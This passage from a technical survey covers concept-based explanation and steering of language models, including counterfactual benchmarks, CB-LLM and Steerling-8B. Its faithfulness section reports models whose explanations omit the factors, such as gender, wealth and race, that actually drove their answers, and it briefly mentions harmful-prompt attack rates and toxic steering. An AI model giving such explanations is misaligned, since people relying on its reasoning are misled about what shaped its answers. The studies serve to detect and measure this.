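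Because rewriting is slow and expensive, the researchers also tried matching, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. A program searches a collection for a review that praises the service and otherwise resembles the original, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The estimated effect is the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews.

Gat and colleagues tested both methods on CEBaB, using its human rewrites as the reference. Across five classifiers, the average error was 0.30 for ChatGPT's rewrites, 0.52 for their best matching method and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review, where 0 is perfect. Averaging over ten rewrites or matches per review reduced the error of every method.

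In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out that human rewrites are only approximations. They built a benchmark in which a program controls the concepts. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts, and job applicants' personal statements. For each dataset, they specified which concepts influence which others. In the personal statements, for example, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, which influence how qualified the applicant is.

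The program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text that fits these values, a template and an invented persona. To make the edited version, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

The next table compares three methods that appear in both studies. The last column shows how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects each output more. Guessing would be right about half the time. The tasks differ, so the errors are comparable only within a column.

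| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Correct order on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a model trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Rewriting was the best of the three on CEBaB and the worst on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short review, but that this doesn't guarantee they reproduce the process that generated the data. Gat and colleagues proved that rewriting always ranks concepts in the right order, but the proof in effect assumes that the rewrites are accurate on average.

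The right method also depends on the question. LIBERTy's reference effects include indirect ones, such as the effect of gender through education. To test whether gender directly affects a hiring model's decision, one would keep education fixed, and these reference effects would be the wrong ones to compare against.

Even the best method was less accurate for large models, with an error of 0.16 for a small fine-tuned classifier and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The three concepts that most affected GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race, but the method listed age instead of race.

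Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacts little to race, gender and age, probably because of its safety training. This is true for the job applications, but in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any other model. It also reacted weakly to some medical symptoms, so its weak reactions may be partly due to having had no training on these artificial datasets.

### Removing or replacing single words

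A chatbot's free-form answer has no star rating to compare, so Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, measure how much the answer's meaning changes. The concepts in their method, ConceptX, are single words from the prompt that have many connections in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts.

ConceptX keeps random subsets of these words in the prompt and deletes the rest, or replaces them with neutral words or opposites. For each subset S, it computes

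v(S) = cos(E(answer to the edited prompt), E(target))

importance of a word = average v(S) with the word − average v(S) without it

Here E is an embedding model and cos is cosine similarity. The target is usually the original answer, but it can be a reference text or a single word such as "woman".

Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 prompts that ended with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and were likely to elicit stereotypes. ConceptX ranked the gender word among the two most important in over half of the cases. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every word, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX had an easier task because it does not rank words such as "you" and "are".

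They also removed the word each method ranked most important from film reviews and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. With Mistral 7B as the model to explain, the probability changed by 0.25 for ConceptX's choice, 0.24 for TokenSHAP's and 0.13 for a random word. TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX with Gemma 3, which the researchers attribute to words like "not" that ConceptX ignores. Asking GPT-4o mini to pick the word worked best, with a change of 0.42. However, a separate classifier measured these changes, so they show which words carry sentiment in general, not which ones influenced Mistral or Gemma.

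A test with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers is more informative because it used Mistral's own responses. Removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest reduced the share of successful attacks from 46% to 24%, while removing TokenSHAP's choice reduced it to 31%. A prompt reminding the model to behave safely reduced the share to 22%, so the main advantage of ConceptX is that it identifies a specific word.

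### Asking the model which factors mattered

The easiest way to get an explanation of a model's decision is to ask the model, but its answer needs checking. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

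Their test compares the measured effect of each concept with how often the model cites it:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, their current values and plausible alternatives. It also assigns each concept to a category, such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question without one of the concepts. For questions about two people, it also writes a version that swaps the concept between them, such as their genders.
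3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its reasoning each time.
4. A statistical model estimates the probability of each answer. Fifty responses give a noisy estimate, so it pools information across questions by assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. The effect of a concept is the average, over its edited versions, of

   Σ over answers y of P(y | edited) × log(P(y | edited) / P(y | original))

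A concept's effect is 0 if editing it leaves the model's answers unchanged. GPT-4o reads the model's explanations for the original question and marks which concepts they present as reasons. A concept's mention rate is the share of explanations that cite it. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their mention rates, and it is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts that influenced it.

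Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, in a version that adds weak evidence about each person. They also used 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. For the MedQA questions, they only removed concepts, because it is hard to judge the consequences of changing a clinical value. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

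| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.00) | – |

The weaker models scored higher, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order.

One social question describes two volunteers at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while a rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose which man is generally incompetent or answer that the question can't be answered.

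| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention rate | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models almost always declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. But when GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both models often chose the man asking for help. So the mention of wealth was part of the reason they had declined, probably because of safety training. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when the question described him as rich as when it described him as poor, but its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth.

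Another question asks who was trying to buy drugs, a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a white woman asking about prices. GPT-4o chose the woman 8% of the time. When the question omitted race and gender, GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time. It also chose this person considerably more often when the question described them as a Black man than as a white woman. Its explanations never cited race or gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, cited race or gender in 54% of its explanations for not answering, but it declined just as often when the question omitted them.

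The omissions also occurred on medical questions. For a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

All three main models scored 0.95 on five social questions with clear answers, which suggests that the low scores elsewhere don't simply come from a faulty test. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not improve their explanations, and GPT-3.5's score fell to 0.61.

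However, the score is a correlation, which ignores the size of the effects, so a model can score well on a question where no concept had much effect. On one question about two office workers, no concept had an effect above 0.03 on GPT-4o, yet it scored 0.80. The score also doesn't reflect how harmful an omission is. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, but its explanations concealed social bias more often. The rewrites also contain errors. In the drugs question, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the people's race, but it changed their gender too.

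### What tests of newer models found

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure, the opposite of Matton and colleagues' ranking. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own answer. Here too, larger models did better, succeeding much more often, but success partly reflects skill at editing.

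Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact. They used pairs of real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two features. Five other language models predicted how the tested model would answer the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

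gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. The gain increased with model size among the Qwen 3 models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

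Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date.

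Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only two to four percentage points, so most of it comes from reasons another capable model could also give. They interpret the remaining difference as self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour.

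Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour in real conversations by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The agent also wrote an explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers treated only the measured changes as ground truth. They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations, including natural language autoencoders, helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of such edits, and found that none improved on reading the conversation alone.

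*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses measured effects as a training signal, rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if and only if adding that factor changed its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, which complicates tests of faithfulness. A single changed answer may therefore be due to chance, so Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per version.

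### Estimated effects and exact contributions

All these explanations are estimates and can be wrong about the model. In the lobster example, the effect of 1.23 stars would be misleading if the rewrite had also made the review sound more enthusiastic about the food. The list of concepts could also omit something that mattered, such as the price.

In a bottleneck with a final linear layer, each concept's contribution to the output is exact, but its score may not measure the concept it is named after. When a review is edited to change its description of the waiter, anyone can see that change by comparing the two versions, but it is uncertain how much of the change in the rating is due to it.

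More rewrites and repeated runs can make that estimate more reliable, but repeating a bottleneck's arithmetic cannot expose a misnamed score.

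## Adding a concept layer to a text generator by fine-tuning

A few concept scores cannot determine the next token, so a text generator also needs a side channel of unnamed units, and the model may rely on it instead of the named concepts. The side channel is computed from the same hidden state as the concept layer. That state already encodes whether the text is a complaint or a news item about sport, so the final linear layer can predict the next token well from the side channel alone. The ordinary training loss depends only on the predictions, so training may give the named concepts weights close to zero. Their scores can still be accurate, because a separate loss trains them, but raising one would hardly change the text.

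### Unnamed units in image generators

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, dealt with this problem in image generators. Their concept layer gives each concept, such as smiling, a vector w⁺ for "present", a vector w⁻ for "absent" and a probability ĉ that the concept is present. The layer passes on a mixture of the two vectors:

w = ĉ w⁺ + (1 − ĉ) w⁻

Setting ĉ to 1 turns the concept on. An additional "unknown" vector carries whatever the list of concepts leaves out. To keep this vector from duplicating the concepts, the researchers added a penalty to the task and concept losses:

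total loss = task loss + α × concept loss + β × average |cos(w_i, w_unknown)|

The penalty is zero when the unknown vector is at right angles to every concept vector.

Steering was measured by generating images that lacked a concept according to a classifier, turning the concept on, and counting how often the classifier then detected it. On photographs of faces with eight concepts, the full design succeeded 25.6% of the time. The rate fell to 19.9% without the right-angle penalty and to 11.0% without the concept loss.

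Removing the unknown vector, which makes the bottleneck strict, worsened steering and badly damaged the images. The rate fell to 16.5%, and the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, rose to 44.1. Complete concept bottleneck models had a distance of about 9, almost the same as ordinary generators.

The usual ways of controlling such generators, such as giving them the labels as an extra input, succeeded in at most 9.2% of attempts with eight concepts and 5.4% with 40. With 40 concepts, the best bottleneck version succeeded in 23.1% of attempts, more than four times as often, though it still failed in about three out of four.

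The right-angle penalty also allows the unknown vector to encode the concept. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0) for a smiling face and (−1, 0) for a serious one, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) for the smiling face and (0, −1) for the serious one. The two vectors are at right angles for both faces, so the penalty is zero, yet either vector reveals whether the face is smiling. Ismail and colleagues tested only images, and they noted that it is less clear what the concepts should be for text.

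### How CB-LLM trains its side channel

The text-generating version of CB-LLM tries to remove concept information directly from the side channel. Sun and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the same four datasets as their classifiers. They used each dataset's classes as the concepts, so the film and Yelp review datasets have two each, AG News has four and DBpedia has 14.

At each position in a text, Llama produces a hidden state. The concept layer turns it into one score c_j per class and sets negative scores to zero. The side channel, running in parallel, turns the same hidden state into unnamed values z_m. A new final linear layer reads both:

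logit of token y = Σ_j c_j W_jy + Σ_m z_m U_my

All the parts train together on a sum of five terms:

total loss = concept loss + token loss + λ × penalty on W + detection loss + entropy loss

The concept loss measures how well the scores identify the text's class, and the token loss is the usual next-token prediction error. The penalty is again the elastic net, which leaves each concept connected to relatively few tokens and so makes its weights easier to read. Because the penalty doesn't apply to U, it raises the loss only when the model uses named concepts, so if anything it favours the side channel of unnamed units.

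The last two terms counteract this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system train towards opposite goals. A small linear classifier reads the side channel and predicts the class. The detection loss trains the classifier to be right, while the entropy loss trains the side channel to make the classifier's predictions as even as possible:

entropy loss = Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. With the four AG News topics, a prediction of 97% for one and 1% for each of the others gives −0.17, while four equal probabilities give −1.39, the lowest possible value. If the side channel no longer reveals the topic, the final layer has to rely on the concept scores for anything that depends on the topic. The classifier is needed only during training, and the whole process takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

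A linear classifier can miss information that the final layer can use. Suppose one unnamed unit in the side channel is +3 in half of all sports texts, −3 in the other half, and 0 in every other text. Its average is 0 for every topic, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it. But the final layer could use +3 to make "goal" more likely and −3 to make "match" more likely, and the side channel would then produce sports vocabulary without the named concept. Training a new, nonlinear classifier on the finished side channel would show how much information about the class remains.

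### What the steering scores measure

To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the unit for one class to 100 and the units for all other classes to 0. The model then wrote 100 tokens without a prompt, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The steering score is the share of texts that did.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
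| With adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Guessing among the classes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Adversarial training made a large difference on every dataset. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random. That fits the film reviews, but the score of 0.52 on AG News is about twice what guessing would give, and 0.21 on DBpedia is about three times. So the side channel weakened the named concepts but didn't make them useless.

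The concept scores did not reveal this difference. On DBpedia, the highest-scoring unit matched the text's category 99.3% of the time without adversarial training and 99.2% with it. Checking concept scores against labels, as most of the classifier studies did, therefore cannot show whether a generator uses the scores.

Results with other base models were mostly similar. Steering scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 with Llama 2 13B and between 0.82 and 0.85 with Mistral 7B, except on AG News, where Mistral 7B scored 0.62.

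These scores are little evidence of control over the narrower kind of concept discussed in earlier sections, because the concept layer learns the dataset's classes and RoBERTa classifies the generated text into the same classes. A high score shows that the text resembles a typical sports item or negative review, not that a user can control a single property such as complaints about price. The classifier version of CB-LLM had 248 concepts for Yelp, whereas the generator has two. Sun and colleagues point out that their similarity scores could provide labels for longer lists of concepts, but their steering results cover at most 14 concepts, which are mutually exclusive.

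The formula also shows how simple this kind of steering is. With the sports unit fixed at 100, the concept part of every logit is the constant 100 × W_jy. If the weight for "goal" were 0.04 (an invented figure), the word would gain 4 points at every position, regardless of the preceding text, and its odds would rise about 55-fold. The text stays on topic partly because each new word also depends on the sports words Llama has already generated. A fixed bonus for certain words suits topics, which have their own vocabulary, but it would probably work less well for sarcasm or for a tone that depends on how the words fit together.

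The value of 100 is also the same for every concept and dataset, even though concepts differ in how strongly their weights affect the tokens. Madsen and colleagues instead adjust the strength for each concept so that its largest effect on any token equals the same target.

### The cost in fluency

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

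Sun and colleagues computed the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's text under the original Llama 3 8B, with lower values suggesting more fluent text. A perplexity of 13 means that Llama 3 8B was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 13 equally likely ones.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |
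| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| CB-LLM | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |

Sun and colleagues argue that these differences are too small to affect quality, since the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can quickly reach about 500. This is a fair defence against the suspicion that steering produces gibberish, but it is weaker evidence that the concept layer doesn't reduce quality. On Yelp, CB-LLM's perplexity is about twice that of the ordinary model, which means that the original Llama gave each token of its text about half the probability on average. Including the runs with Llama 2 and Mistral, CB-LLM had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons.

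Adversarial training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the increase in perplexity, except on the film reviews, where it nearly doubled perplexity. On Yelp, most of the increase occurred without it. One possible reason for the increase is that the design replaces Llama's language-modelling head, which was trained on a huge amount of text, with a new final layer fitted to at most 100,000 texts.

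Perplexity is also a rough measure of quality, because it doesn't show whether the texts are varied or make sense. The film reviews in SST2 are short fragments that even the ordinary version of Llama predicts poorly. Having people compare the steered texts with ordinary ones would be a more direct test.

### A chatbot with four named units

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a chatbot, using two public datasets that include harmful requests. Of the chatbot's four named units, two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the response is harmless or toxic. In one example, the unit for harmful requests responds to words such as "kill" in the request.

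The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its steering score was 0.9137. The classification accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the harmful and harmless requests differ. If most of the harmful requests come from one dataset and most of the harmless ones from the other, the unit could score highly by recognising a dataset's style. Requests that disguise a harmful purpose in innocent wording would be a harder test and closer to what a public chatbot receives.

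A steering score of 0.9137 means that about one intervention in twelve failed. This combined score doesn't show how often a response was toxic despite the harmless setting, which is the important figure for safety. Detecting a harmful request doesn't prevent a harmful answer on its own, because someone still has to decide how to set the response units when the request unit signals harm. Anyone with access to the units can also set them to make the chatbot toxic.

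In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues call CB-LLM the first interpretable autoregressive language model, where "autoregressive" means that it writes text token by token. This is true in a limited sense, because the four named units can account for only a small part of what the chatbot writes, and the rest passes through the side channel.

### Protein sequences

Proteins may suit this approach better than ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a language model can learn to predict as it would words, but it chooses among about 20 options instead of 100,000. Biologists also have established properties they want to control, and Ismail and colleagues mention heat stability and toxicity.

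*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design* (2025) applies a concept layer to a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence instead of writing from left to right. Each unit represents one concept, and a linear layer connects the concepts to the predicted amino acids, so researchers can see which properties favour which amino acids. Changing a concept's value altered the corresponding property of the generated proteins three times as much as the comparison methods did. The model's perplexity and performance on later tasks were comparable to those of ordinary protein models.

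A threefold larger change is more informative than a class label because it measures how far a property moved. But it doesn't by itself show that the proteins would work in a laboratory, where a sequence with the right predicted property may still fail to fold.

### How the concept values are chosen

CB-LLM has one unit per concept, so choosing a concept's value is simple. Other generators use several numbers per concept, so someone has to find a combination that represents a value such as "positive". Bing and Shao (2026) show in *The Illusion of Control* that an obvious way of finding one fails and that the usual measurements can miss the failure.

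They worked mainly with restaurant reviews that have four labels: sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. An encoder turns a review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each label, and a small classifier reads each label from its 32 numbers. Another component, the injector, uses the code to modify the hidden states inside the generator. During training, the generator learns to reproduce the review from which the code came. When someone wants a new review, there is no text to encode, so the code has to come from the labels alone. They compared three ways to get one:

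- **Inversion.** A program searches for a code that makes the classifiers predict the desired labels.
- **Reference.** The encoder reads an existing review that has the desired labels.
- **Average.** A small network learns to predict the average code of the training reviews with a given set of labels.

The next table shows how often the generated reviews had the desired labels, averaged over the four labels, for label combinations that never occurred in training. Guessing would be right 42.5% of the time.

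| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124M parameters | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 48.5% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Reference | 49.5% | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.5% | 60.5% |

The average code beats inversion by 7 to 19 points here. The paper also reports a larger advantage of 12 to 35 points, but that compares the two methods on different test sets. Inversion's results were worse than its accuracy suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 20 of the GPT-2 reviews produced by inversion and found none of them fluent, whereas all 20 reviews from the average code were fluent. One of the inversion reviews just repeated the words "class", "kids" and "special".

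Inversion fails because the classifiers can give the desired output for codes that no real review would produce. The inverted codes were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the centre of the training data, compared with about 1.0 for the codes of real reviews. The injector had never processed codes that far from the centre. In Llama, the changes it made grew from about 3 times the size of the hidden state in the first layer to 85 times in the last.

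Adding a penalty that keeps the code near the training data confirmed this explanation. On combinations that occurred in training, the penalty raised GPT-2's accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5% and Llama's from 41.5% to 52.9%. The average code still did much better, at 67.7% for GPT-2 and 81.7% for Llama.

The code of a single reference review usually does worse than the average of many reviews' codes because it also reflects that review's particular wording. With GPT-2, one reference review gave 61.5% on the familiar combinations, while averaging the codes of 256 reviews gave 68.1%, about the same as the small network.

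The failure is easy to overlook because training looks normal to the end and the search finds a code to which the model's own classifiers assign the desired labels. An outside classifier may not detect it either. For one test combination (negative, male, American food, present tense), Llama's inverted codes produced nonsense with an average perplexity of 1,181, but the outside classifiers gave it an average of 64% because they tend to label nonsense as negative, male and present tense.

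CB-LLM's steering scores come from a RoBERTa classifier that can give high scores to unnatural text. Bing and Shao reran the steering test on the published Yelp model and got 0.950, the same score Sun and colleagues reported. They then used that classifier to score text that their own Llama 3 8B generator had produced by inversion. The text scored 0.916, although its perplexity was 432, compared with 17 for text from reference codes. A different sentiment classifier gave it 0.500, the same as guessing.

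CB-LLM's steering score of 0.95 on Yelp is probably not an error of this kind, since its perplexity was only 13. CB-LLM also has no injector, and the only layer after its concept units is linear, so an unusually high value cannot build up through the network in the same way. Its result on film reviews, a steering score of 0.82 with a perplexity of 116, is harder to judge. A second classifier and a sample of the texts would help.

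Bing and Shao also test an ordinary generator trained to respond to labels placed in front of the text. The CB-LLM results lack this comparison, and Sun and colleagues list the ordinary fine-tuned model as having no steering at all. CTRL, a 2019 method of this kind, was right 68.3% of the time on the one combination left out of training, and 65.3% when half the combinations were left out. With a GPT-2 of the same size, the concept code reached 61.5% and 59.5%. The strongest published method did slightly better than CTRL.

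Someone who only wants to control a few labels may therefore do better without a concept layer. Its advantage would have to come from showing how the concepts affect the text, which this design does poorly. Each concept consists of 32 numbers without individual meanings, and they affect the text through many layers instead of through a weighted sum that a person could read.

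## Training a language model from the start with a concept layer

Llama was already trained when Sun and colleagues added a few named units to it, and those units accounted for only a small part of the text. Guide Labs, which built the Atlas list of concepts, instead trained a language model with a concept layer from the start. It released the model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 and published a full technical report in June. In that report, Madsen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has to rearrange what a model has already learned, whereas pretraining can shape what it learns from the beginning.

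Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, 33,732 named concepts from Atlas, and a side channel of 101,196 unnamed concepts that it learned without labels. The company made all the measurements of the model in this section.

### Filling in masked tokens block by block

Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked, or hidden, tokens. It writes one block of 64 tokens at a time, starting with the whole block masked. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, until the block is full. Each position can use earlier blocks and all of its own block, but not later blocks, so the program can store its computations for finished blocks and reuse them.

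Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans a phrase, and a model that fills in 64 positions together can express it anywhere in the block. The mask also gives the model a trained way to represent a missing word, which helps when measuring how much each word of a prompt mattered. The concept layer doesn't need masks, and the researchers also trained left-to-right models with it.

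### Splitting each logit into three parts

For each position, the network produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies h directly by the language-modelling head. Steerling-8B first rebuilds it as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ comes from the named concepts, û from the unnamed ones, and ε is the residual. Every concept has a vector of 4,096 numbers, K_i if it is named and U_j if it is not. Two small networks read h and give each concept a score between 0 and 1, k_i or u_j. The parts are then

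k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i

û = Σ_j u_j U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

The head only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

Each term of the first sum is a named concept's contribution, with K_i · W_y as the concept's weight for the token. As an example with invented figures, suppose the model is filling in the last word of "the waiter slammed the plates down and vanished".

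| Part | "vanished" | "apologised" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Residual | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The logit difference of 1.2 makes "vanished" about 3.3 times as likely as "apologised". The concepts supply most of both logits, but "vanished" is more likely mainly because of the residual, which contains no concepts and supplies 1.0 of the 1.2.

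The sum is exact because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be just as exact with random vectors in place of the concept vectors. As Madsen and colleagues note, h̄ is then identical to h, so the head receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer. A strict bottleneck would instead discard whatever its concepts miss. Changing a concept's score affects the output only if the program holds the residual fixed, because recomputing the residual would cancel the change.

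*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter version of the design. Its concept layer has no residual, so every prediction must go through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions in a smaller model. They kept the residual because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was about 31% without it and 36% with it.

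### Joining chunk labels to tokens

The Atlas labels apply to whole chunks of text, but the model scores every token. Training connects the two with the rule that a chunk shows a concept if at least one of its tokens does:

chunk score = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Here k_t is the concept's score at token t, and the product runs over the masked tokens in the chunk. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chunk score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the concept loss is −log 0.64, or 0.45. If it does not, the loss is −log 0.36, or 1.02.

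Many different token scores can produce the same chunk score. A hundred tokens that each score 0.01 give a chunk score of 0.63, almost the same as in the example, although none of them clearly shows the concept. A score on a single token is therefore weaker evidence than a score for the whole chunk.

The loss also treats every missing label as a sign that the concept is absent. Ismail and colleagues say a missing label means "unknown", but their formula, like the later one, lowers the concept's scores wherever its label is missing.

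Concept leakage is a particular risk early in training, when the scores are unreliable and the word-prediction loss can push them to encode anything that helps predict tokens. The program therefore replaces k̂ with the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts, a technique called teacher forcing. It always does this at the start, and half the time from the midpoint of pretraining. The share falls to zero during mid-training, a shorter stage that follows, because the finished model has to work without labels.

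Withdrawing the true concepts too early makes the learned concepts match their names less well, without a corresponding rise in the ordinary loss. Madsen and colleagues let the share of true concepts fall to zero while pretraining a smaller model. The model predicted words equally well, but the words each concept favoured fitted its name much less closely, with a rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

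### Losses and limits for the rest of the hidden state

Two more losses act on the unnamed concepts. The reconstruction loss trains them to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled concepts:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Here k̂_true is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts. If the annotator missed a concept, its information stays in h − k̂_true, and the unnamed concepts learn to represent it.

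The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones:

independence loss = ‖Ψᵀ Φ‖² / (d² (M − 1))

Φ and Ψ contain k̂ and û for the M masked tokens in a batch, with their averages subtracted. d is 4,096. The loss is zero if no number in û tends to rise or fall with any number in k̂. Like CB-LLM's linear classifier, the loss detects only linear relationships.

The total loss is the sum of the word-prediction, concept, reconstruction and independence losses, weighted equally. To stop the model from relying on the residual, the program applies dropout, setting a random 10% of the residual's values to zero in pretraining and 30% in mid-training.

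However, the residual cannot disappear entirely. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues store the 101,196 unnamed vectors as the product of two smaller matrices, so û can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. Anything in the other dimensions must come from the named concepts or the residual.

Mid-training also limits each token to its 32 highest-scoring named concepts and 128 highest-scoring unnamed ones, so an explanation has at most 160 concepts plus the residual. This limit makes the names matter more. There are eight times as many named vectors as dimensions, so even nonsense concepts could work if the model could combine them freely.

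### Tracing an output to concepts, prompt words and training texts

To explain a passage, the program adds up each concept's contributions over the tokens in a chunk and ranks the concepts by their totals. These totals are exact, given the scores.

Attribution to the prompt is an estimate. It uses a method called integrated gradients, which moves a prompt word's embedding in S small steps from the mask's embedding to its real value and measures how sensitive the output is at each step:

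attribution = (1/S) Σ_s (T_word − T_mask) · (gradient of the logit at step s)

T stands for an embedding. Madsen and colleagues argue that starting from the mask suits Steerling-8B because it has been trained on masks, whereas most models never learn to represent a missing word. This is a good reason, but training uses either the mask or the real word, never a blend of the two, so the model has not been trained on the steps in between. Replacing the word with a mask and running the model again would avoid the problem.

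The third method searches about 11 billion chunks of training data. A small network converts the model's hidden states for an output chunk into an embedding, and a search program finds the training chunks with the most similar embeddings. In a test with 1,000 of these training chunks, the search returned the right chunk in its top ten results 96.8% of the time. The test did not measure how well the small network converts hidden states.

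Madsen and colleagues say that the method finds similar texts and does not show which ones caused the output. Guide Labs' marketing is less careful, and its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing outputs to the documents that shaped them. In one of its examples, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was the 44th US president is matched to a text about Abraham Lincoln.

### Steering by adding a concept's vector

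To steer the model towards a concept c, the program scales K_c to length 1, which gives e_c, and adds it to the hidden state at every position that is still masked:

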